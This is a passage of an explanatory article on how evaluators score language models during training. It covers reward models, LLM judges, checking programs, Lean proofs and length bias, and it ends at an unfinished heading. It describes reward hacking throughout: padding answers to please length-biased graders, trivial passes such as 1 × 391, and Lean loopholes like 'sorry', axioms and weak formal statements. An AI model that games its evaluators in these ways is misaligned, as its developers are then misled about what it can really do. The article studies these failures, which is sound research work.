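# Shortcuts that AI evaluators can use and the systems they train cannot

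## How one network is trained on another's scores

A language model is trained in two broad phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this later training uses scores. The model produces an answer, a separate evaluator grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. The evaluator can be a second network, an ordinary computer program or a person. The network that produces the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards.

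The evaluator often has the easier job. This may be because checking an answer takes less work than producing one, or because the evaluator relies on an easily measured cue, such as length, that tends to accompany quality. Researchers call the difference between how well a system checks answers and how well it produces them the generation-verification gap. The gap matters for AI oversight because people who cannot do a task themselves might still be able to judge a machine's attempts at it. But a policy trained against an easy test may find a way to pass it without producing good answers.

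Factoring 391 means finding two whole numbers whose product is 391, in this case 17 and 23. Someone working by hand would divide by the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and only 17 leaves no remainder. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. For the product of two ten-digit primes, the same search takes more than 50 million divisions, but the check is still one multiplication.

### Reward models, judges and checking programs

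For many tasks, nobody can write down a test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can choose between them, but neither is the correct one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects such choices and fits a reward model to them, which is a network that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, adding a small output layer that gives a score instead of the next word. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same question, each labeled to show which answer a person preferred.

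The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose 17 × 23 scores 2.0 and a wrong answer, 13 × 31, scores 0.5. The formula gives the probability that the person chooses 17 × 23 as 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Here that loss is 0.20 if the person chose 17 × 23 and 1.70 if the person chose 13 × 31, so a surprising label moves the scores much more than an expected one. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean "correct". The formula also contains nothing about multiplication,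 so any feature that separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones will lower the loss.

Researchers usually test a finished reward model by its ranking accuracy. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of new pairs of answers in which the preferred answer scores higher, with ties counting half.

An LLM (large language model) judge requires no fitting. Developers give a general-purpose language model a prompt containing grading instructions, the question and two answers, and the model replies with a verdict. A judge can also grade one answer at a time. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models, which requires a short explanation and then a choice of A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the answers' length and order. Both were evidently expected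 to affect the verdict, and nothing in the procedure enforces the instruction. LLM judges save the cost of collecting human preferences, but they tend to do worse on benchmarks for reward models than networks trained for the purpose.

A program can grade a task that has a checkable answer. Lambert and his co-workers named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024. The program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. In the simplest version, it returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the task were to factor 391, the program would extract the two factors and check that their product is 391.

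*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all these arrangements as functions that turn a question and an answer into a single number. Each function gives the same number to many different behaviours, and the training algorithm receives only that number.

### What a score does to the policy

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy gives N answers to the same question, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a policy factors 391 correctly in one attempt out of ten. Among 16 independent attempts, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.9^16, about 81 per cent, and an evaluator that checks each answer by multiplying the factors will find it. An evaluator that favours the longest working will pick a correct answer only 10 per cent of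 the time if length is unrelated to correctness.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a batch of questions, the evaluator scores the answers, and the algorithm shifts the network's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Then the cycle starts again with the altered policy, often thousands of times. Over so many rounds the policy can drift a long way from the fluent model it started as, and into repetitive or nonsensical text. Most RLHF systems as of 2026, according to Lambert, hold it back with a KL penalty. They maximise

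average score − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the trained probability divided by the starting one. If the starting policy gave an answer a probability of 0.01 and the trained policy gives it 0.5, the logarithm is log 50, or 3.9. With β set at 0.1, the penalty reduces the reward for that answer by 0.39 points. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the change is an improvement, so raising the probability of the answer 17 × 23 from 10 to 90 per cent reduces the reward by as much as the same increase for a long and muddled answer.

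In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a policy's true score changes as it is optimised harder against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people to provide the true score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-N, whose KL distance is log N − (N − 1)/N, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the peak was later and higher for larger reward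 models. A KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

How far one can safely optimize a policy against a reward model also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 per cent. Raising the KL budget much beyond that logarithm brings no further gain and risks a loss.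 The rule held for best-of-N and for a second method that reweights the policy's answers by their score.

Neither study can show what a policy does when people misjudge an answer, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The curves also don't show which features of the answers earned undeserved reward.

### Shortcuts in the evaluator

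Older research explains where such features come from. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned only their positions. In real cases, one classifier recognised cows by the grass around them, and another detected pneumonia in X-rays largely by identifying which hospital had taken the scan, partly from a metal token in the image.

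A reward model can pick up shortcuts in the same way. Suppose that in its training pairs, the people who factored numbers correctly also tended to write out more of their working. Length then predicts the preferred answer, and a reward model that scores by length will rank new pairs from the same source fairly accurately. Geirhos and colleagues stress that such a test cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule. An image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them may be shown cows on grass for years, but training a policy against a reward model changes the answers the model has to score. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length, which selection can push to a range where it no longer predicts quality as it did before.

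The harm a cue does depends on how the policy can respond to it, and this differs among three evaluators for the factoring task.

One evaluator multiplies the two factors and compares the product with 391. The product is a task-bound cue, meaning that the policy can change it but can only bring it to 391 by supplying correct factors.

Another evaluator gives the higher score to the longer working. The policy can raise its score by adding lines that restate the problem or promise to double-check, without improving the factors. After training, it can end up writing three paragraphs in support of a wrong answer, 13 × 31, which is 403, and outscoring the correct answer, 17 × 23, given without working. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to measure. Real reward models and judges also respond to length.

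A third evaluator compares two answers and always chooses the one it reads second. Real judges show milder order effects. Position is a fixed cue because the policy writes the answer but doesn't control where it appears. If the developer shuffles the order, 17 × 23 and 13 × 31 each win half the time, so the verdicts don't show which answer is better, and over many rounds they don't push the policy toward either one.

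Research on strategic classification, which studies people who alter what a classifier reads about them, makes a similar distinction. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as a change that alters the classifier's output but not the true label, and improvement as a change that alters both. The standard example, which also appears in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024), contrasts cheating on an exam with studying for it. Much of this literature sorts features in advance into those that people can game and those they can only improve. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) does not sort them in advance. Its model allows both gaming and improvement, and how much gaming is possible depends on the classifier in use. Similarly, whether a cue is task-bound depends on the whole check and on what the policy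 can do, as the multiplication test shows.

### A correct check that tests too little

A program that checks only whether the product is 391 accepts 1 × 391. The multiplication is right and the program has no bug, but 391 hasn't been factored. The same trick works for every number, so a policy trained on thousands of factoring problems could learn to put a 1 in front of each and collect full reward without factoring anything. The check becomes tied to the task once the program also requires whole numbers greater than 1, which rules out 1 × 391, 2 × 195.5 and −17 × −23. Because 17 and 23 are both prime, only 17 × 23 remains.

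There is some disagreement about how serious this problem is in practice. Lambert writes that most RLVR systems do without a learned reward model because over-optimisation is not much of a danger in mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues think verifiable rewards can be hacked too, because a check on the final answer gives a guess with invented working the same reward as a real derivation. Both can be right. A program that checks factorisations of 391 by multiplying the factors will not accept 13 × 31, whereas a learned evaluator might. But the program guarantees only what it tests, so it will accept 1 × 391 unless someone has forbidden that answer.

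### Two ways of using a shortcut

A policy might use a shortcut to find a good answer or to get a good score, and length shows the difference most clearly. In the example, length helps the evaluator judge which of two finished answers is better, but it doesn't help the policy find the factors. Knowing that good answers tend to be long does not tell the policy that 17 divides 391. The policy can still get a high score by writing at length. Extra lines do help when they carry out further divisions, and models that reason at length before answering often do better as a result. But an evaluator that measures only length gives padding, which is easier to write, the same score as divisions.

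With the stricter multiplication check, the policy can multiply candidate factors before it answers, but it still has to come up with the candidates, and its score rises only if it does. The order of presentation doesn't help the policy solve problems or earn reward. Saying that a policy "cannot use" an evaluator's shortcut is therefore ambiguous, because the policy may be unable to solve problems with the shortcut but still able to earn reward from it.

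The nine cases that follow range from puzzles with exact answers to research that no one can fully check. The same four questions apply to each:

1. What does the evaluator read? The instructions may say "accuracy" while the score follows something else, and a test on ordinary pairs of answers may not reveal it.
2. Can the policy change it? If not, the cue adds error to the scores but gives the policy nothing to aim at.
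3. Does changing it require doing the task well? The thing to look for is the counterpart of 1 × 391, the least effort that still passes.
4. What happened when someone trained the policy, or selected its answers, against the score? Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the policy already produces now and then, so a policy that never happens to write 1 × 391 will not learn the trick, however well it would pay.

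## Checking what the model cannot produce: graph cycles and facts

In some tasks, a right answer is much easier to recognise than to produce, and the evaluator can recognise it without a crude cue such as length. In graph puzzles, this advantage comes from the mathematics of the problem. On questions of fact, it comes from the way language models learn and is less dependable.

### Finding a round trip and checking one

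A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and lines between some of them, called edges. Ten towns and the roads between them form a graph. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along existing roads that visits every town exactly once and ends where it began. Checking a proposed trip means confirming that it names each town once and looking up ten roads. Finding one may require searching through 181,440 possible orders, counting trips that differ only in direction or starting point as the same. A computer can search them all in an instant. With thirty towns, a check needs only thirty road lookups, but there are about 4.4 × 10^30 possible orders, and a computer trying a billion of them a second would need about 140 trillion years. Cleverer methods skip most of the orders and handle thirty towns easily, but in the worst case the time they need still grows exponentially with the number of towns.

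Computer scientists describe this contrast with two classes of problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Factoring and the Hamiltonian cycle problem are both in NP. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is also among the hardest in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, making P and NP the same. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved this or that finding cycles is hard. Outside NP, the evaluator's advantage can disappear. For example, there is no general method even for checking whether a given program will run forever.

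### A network that checks cycles it cannot produce

Razin and colleagues used the cycle puzzle to test an explanation of why one type of reward model does worse than another. A language model with an added output layer that gives a score is what they call an explicit reward model. The network condenses the question and answer into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, and the output layer turns that list into the score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score comes from the probabilities that the language model gives to answers:

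score = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

Here β is a fixed positive number that sets the scale. An answer scores above zero if training has made the model more likely to write it. If its probability has doubled and β is 0.5, the score is 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training chat models, fits these scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the scores trains the model that writes the answers, so the policy and the evaluator are the same network.

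Implicit reward models often rank new answers less accurately than explicit ones trained on the same data. Some researchers suspected that this was because an implicit model both writes and scores answers. To give correct answers high scores, it has to become more likely to write them. If writing them is harder than checking them, one would expect it to end up worse at checking than a model that only has to check.

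Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B, a small open language model with about a billion parameters. They generated 1,000 graphs for training and 200 for testing, each with ten vertices. They built each graph by drawing a Hamiltonian cycle through the vertices in random order, then adding each remaining edge with probability 0.2. Each graph came with two orderings of the vertices, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. Both types of reward model learned to rank the training pairs perfectly. On the test graphs, the explicit models ranked 98.0 per cent of the pairs correctly and the implicit models 99.3 per cent, averaged over three training runs. The researchers then had the implicit models write one cycle for every graph, including the training graphs, and none was correct. Graphs with eight or twelve vertices gave similar results.

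The double role therefore did not stop the network from learning to check, but it is less clear how thorough its check was. In graphs built this way, a random ordering follows an existing edge on fewer than four of its ten steps, on average. If the wrong orderings were random, a network could tell them from true cycles by roughly counting the valid steps. An ordering with nine valid steps out of ten would be a harder test, and a policy trained against the score might well produce such orderings.

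A theorem in the same paper shows how a network can check answers that it almost never writes. Call an implicit reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Theorem 1 shows that such a verifier can exist even when its chance of writing a correct answer satisfies

new chance ≤ starting chance × e^(δ/β)

Suppose the starting model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and let δ = 1 and β = 0.5. Then e^(δ/β) = e², or about 7.4, so the verifier's own chance of writing a correct answer does not need to be higher than 7.4 in a billion. At that rate, a verifier that ranks every pair correctly would still need about 135 million attempts, on average, to write a correct answer.

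The proof constructs the verifier by multiplying the probability of every correct answer by 7.4, then dividing all the probabilities by whatever number makes them add up to 1 again. The division lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. The multiplication raises each correct answer's score by 0.5 × ln 7.4, or about 1, relative to the wrong answers. Because the score depends only on the proportional change in an answer's probability, an answer can score high while remaining extremely unlikely.

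The limit loosens as the ratio of δ to β grows. In the experiment β was 0.01, so a margin δ of 1 would allow the chance to grow by a factor of e^100, which is too large to be a useful limit. A margin of 0.02 lowers the factor to 7.4, and any positive margin is enough to rank answers correctly. The theorem also leaves open whether training will find such a verifier, though the experiment shows that it can at least come close. The theorem's construction assumes that the correct answers are already known.

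Razin and colleagues did not train a policy against these scores. Doing so would have helped little, because neither best-of-N selection nor reinforcement learning can use correct answers that the policy never produces. An accurate check helps much more when the policy already succeeds sometimes, for example when it factors 391 correctly in one attempt out of ten.

### An evaluator that learns the wording

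Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit reward models to a reliance on particular words rather than to their double role. When training raises an explicit model's score for one answer, its scores for answers with similar hidden representations tend to rise too, and sentences with similar meanings usually have similar representations. An implicit model can raise a score only by making specific words more probable. Because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely in the same place, although the two mean the same thing.

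The researchers showed the effect with questions that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that expressed disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both types ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. The researchers then reworded the answers, using "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, far worse than guessing, because training them to prefer agreement in the original wording had taught them to prefer disagreement in the new one.

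The effect was weaker on ordinary chat data. The researchers trained both types of reward model on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences between chat answers, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish, and they tested the reward models on mathematics and code.

| Test answers | Explicit: pairs ranked correctly (%) | Implicit: pairs ranked correctly (%) |
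|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models did better on all four chat tests. But paraphrasing lowered both types' scores by six to seven percentage points, and translation lowered the explicit models' scores more than the implicit models'. The implicit models already did worse on the original wording. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, since new answers differ in wording from the training answers even before paraphrasing. That is plausible, but the chat results alone don't establish it.

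A second experiment gives stronger support. After training on RewardMATH, explicit and implicit models both correctly ranked about 97 per cent of new pairs from that collection. On the RewardBench mathematics questions, which the researchers treat as similar in content but different in wording, the explicit models reached 98.8 per cent and the implicit ones 51.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. The paper does not explain why, despite this result, implicit models trained on chat did so well on some of the mathematics and code.

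The cycle puzzle could not have exposed this weakness, because every answer was a list of ten vertex numbers. In most other tasks, wording is an easy cue for an evaluator to use. A policy can adopt the phrases the evaluator learned to prefer without improving the content of its answers, and the evaluator can rank a good answer lower because its wording is unfamiliar.

### Facts that a model recognises before it can recall them

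An evaluator can work out from the graph whether a Hamiltonian cycle is correct, but a language model asked whether Paris is the capital of France has to rely on what it learned in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) therefore separate a factual generation-verification gap from a computational one, which covers problems such as the Hamiltonian cycle. The factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it out of a list. They also describe an aesthetic gap, in which a reader can recognise that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write anything like it. They say that many computational problems are provably harder to solve than to check. For problems like the Hamiltonian cycle, however, proving this would require showing that P and NP differ.

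The researchers studied facts because a fact has a right answer and because they could control which sentences a model learned it from. They invented 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, so that none could already be in a model's training data. One was that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used other language models to help write ten differently worded training sentences for each fact. They then trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

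The researchers trained the models only on the sentences, not on the test questions. They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by proposing a cure and asking whether it was correct. Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones counted equally, so a model that accepted everything would score 50 per cent. The researchers also asked whether each proposed answer was incorrect, because language models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests.

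The experiment had three phases:

- **Acquisition.** The models learned the invented facts. In all eight, verification improved before generation, and for a time a model could verify facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. With more training the gap usually closed, though the smaller Phi-4 model never closed it. The training loss fell steadily throughout and gave no sign of when the gap opened or closed.
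- **Continual learning.** The researchers went on to train the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Generation of the invented facts collapsed. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off well above generation, at a higher level in the larger models and in those that had spent longer on the invented facts.
- **Updating.** The researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer, and trained the models on those. When asked for the answer, the models now gave the new one. When asked to check a proposed answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one.

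Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification comes first partly because the model only has to choose between "true" and "false", whereas to name the drug it has to produce every piece of an unfamiliar word in the right order. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. The wrong answers in the control questions paired an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model that registered only whether two names had appeared together in its training text would reject that pairing and accept the true one. It would also accept both answers after an update, because both had appeared with the disease. The experiments don't show that the models work this way, but this mechanism would be a shortcut in the evaluator and would fit all three sets of results.

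To see whether commercial models have the same gap, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models about S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Stock prices get far more coverage online than lottery numbers, and recent years get more than earlier ones. When facts had little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify them. With more coverage, they could verify many facts that they could not produce, and with the most coverage they could do both.

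The size of the gap depends on whether we correct for guessing. Averaged over the three subjects, the largest GPT 5.4 model produced 45 per cent of the answers and scored 73 per cent on verification, a gap of 28 points. But guessing earns 50 per cent on verification and almost nothing on generation. If we rescale verification so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score stays at 100, the model's 73 becomes 46, about the same as its generation score. The largest Gemini 3 model scores 66 on rescaled verification and 65 on generation. Davidson and colleagues define a verification score that subtracts what guessing would earn, but they don't use it for the gaps they tabulate for these models.

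The averages hide cases in which checking was clearly better. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80 per cent of correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones, which is 68 per cent of the way from guessing to perfection. If two people disagree about the score of such a game and one of them is right, the model will accept only the right claim about 70 per cent of the time and only the wrong claim 2.4 per cent of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

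### How a checker passes outdated claims

Suppose a developer uses one of the updated models to score a policy's answers about medicine. The evaluator accepts Hoibalbali, which was the right cure before the update, and it also accepts the new cure. Because both answers get full reward, training would not push the policy to drop the outdated one, and a policy trained on older text may keep giving it. Davidson and colleagues did not train a policy against such an evaluator, but its verdicts would have this effect.

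This happens because the new training sentences gave a new cure without stating that the old one no longer worked. News reports often do the same. An article about a newly appointed minister need not mention that the previous one has left. Such text provides a model with evidence for both answers and none against either.

Here the model answers more reliably than it checks. When the researchers asked an updated model for the cure, it gave the new one. A developer could therefore have the evaluator answer the question before it sees the policy's answer, and then compare the two. This method gives up the supposed advantage of checking an answer over producing one, and it works only for facts the evaluator can recall.

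The commercial models showed a milder form of the problem. The researchers asked them which song had held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100, an American chart, in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference faded as the interval grew to five weeks. A policy can benefit from this weakness by accident, since a model with a vague memory of the charts is likely to name a song from a nearby week.

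Raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium increased the share of correct statements it accepted from 71 to 91 per cent, but reduced the share of false statements it rejected from 54 to 43 per cent. Adding a second model also helps less when the models' errors are correlated. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17 per cent of cases, more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

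### Proofs that a machine can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof without relying on memory or wording. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do this checking because it involves so many steps. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. A user writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows. Proofs can build on mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

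Writing formal proofs used to take so long that few people did it. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 AI systems began writing formal proofs on a large scale. On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a solution can "blow up", or grow without limit in a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. A Lean version accompanied the announcement, and Hales lists the result among the theorems that now have formal proofs.

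Among evaluators, Lean comes closest to checking factors by multiplying them. A policy can't change Lean's verdict by making its proof longer, more confident or more elegant. A language model can also grade an ordinary written proof step by step, but it may overlook a gap that Lean would reject. Checking a proof in Lean can take a lot of computing power, however. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes how Anthropic asked him to look at the 13 million lines of Lean it had produced for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could complete the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

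Two loopholes in Lean are easy to close. The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on the rest, and users can add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A policy could use either to "prove" any statement, so a sensible grader forbids both. Lean has also had a bug that could let through an invalid proof, as Xena notes. But even a flawless checker tests only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement is the one people meant.

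Xena illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers" instead of positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no correct proof of it exists. A policy asked to prove or disprove the statement could disprove it in one line by setting all three numbers to zero. This is the counterpart of factoring 391 as 1 × 391, because the disproof is valid but shows nothing about Fermat's theorem.

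A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than the claim it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered its main result.

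The written argument needs its own check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with the Navier–Stokes result and that its Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When the two differ in this way, the formal theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument.

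It is safest for people to settle the formal statement before the policy starts work, so that the policy can change only the proof. An expert can check the statement of a problem about whole numbers in a minute, but checking can take far longer in advanced mathematics. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a badly garbled version of the theorem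 would probably have been false and so impossible to prove. That reasoning works less well for an open conjecture, where an easy proof may be a sign that the formal statement is too weak.

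## Longer answers score higher

Lean can check a proof, but no program can decide whether an answer about the causes of the First World War is helpful, so developers rely on learned reward models for such questions. Length is the best-studied cue in these models. A policy can easily write more, but a longer answer may also contain more information, so a preference for length is not always a mistake.

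Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from length. They used three collections of comparisons:

- **WebGPT** has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two long answers to a question.
- **Stack** has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
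- **RLCD** has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A language model wrote both replies, under prompts designed to make one more helpful than the other.

For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy, both based on Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the policy by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. Training made the average answer longer in all three cases, from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

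### Comparing answers of similar length

To separate the effect of length from the other effects of training, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide. They compared the average reward before and after training within each band, then averaged the differences across bands. If training had only made answers longer, the average reward within each band would not have changed.

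On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2 per cent of the gain was not due to length. That share was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length band. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15 per cent on WebGPT, 19 per cent on RLCD and 57 per cent on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

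### Training on length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 78-token answer to a WebGPT question would score 0.5 regardless of its content. To compare policies, the researchers had a panel of LLM judges choose between each policy's answers and the starting model's on 500 new questions.

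| How the answers were produced | WebGPT: win rate (%) | Stack: win rate (%) | RLCD: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length formula | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53 | 58 | 51 |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model. Length alone does not seem to explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of the time. The result on RLCD was similar.

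Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains this. Repetitive text is very unlikely under the starting model, so it incurs a large penalty, and the policy has to lengthen its answers with text more like ordinary description. If so, lengthening answers is not entirely easy for a policy that has to stay close to a fluent model. The experiment still reflects badly on the learned reward models. After training on tens of thousands of comparisons, they beat the length formula only on WebGPT, by two percentage points, and did one point worse on each of the other two collections.

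### What the early fixes cost

The researchers tried to reduce the effect of length at two stages. During reinforcement learning, they rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, strengthened the KL penalty or left long answers out of the updates. In other runs, they changed the comparisons used to train the reward model. They balanced the pairs so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as longer, added pairs in which an answer to the question beat an answer to a different question, or kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had been unsure.

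The table gives the percentage of questions on which the judges preferred the resulting policy to the standard PPO policy, with the average length in tokens in brackets. A dash means there was no result, usually because training failed to raise the reward.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 50 (230) | 50 (257) | 50 (94) |
| Rescale the rewards | 49 (128) | 46 (249) | 41 (82) |
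| Penalise length | – | – | 44 (72) |
| Strengthen the KL penalty | 45 (120) | 45 (250) | 43 (97) |
| Leave out long answers | 48 (127) | – | – |
| Balance the pairs by length | – | 57 (148) | 44 (82) |
| Add answers to other questions | 49 (139) | 58 (256) | 44 (112) |
| Keep only uncertain pairs | 44 (141) | 44 (244) | 50 (97) |

Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT nearly halved the length of the answers, and judges preferred them almost as often. Otherwise, changes to reinforcement learning usually produced answers that the judges considered worse, and every resulting policy still wrote longer answers than the starting model.

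Balancing the pairs worked very well on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard policy. On WebGPT, it removed the reward model's preference for length but also reduced its ranking accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

### Why a reward model learns length

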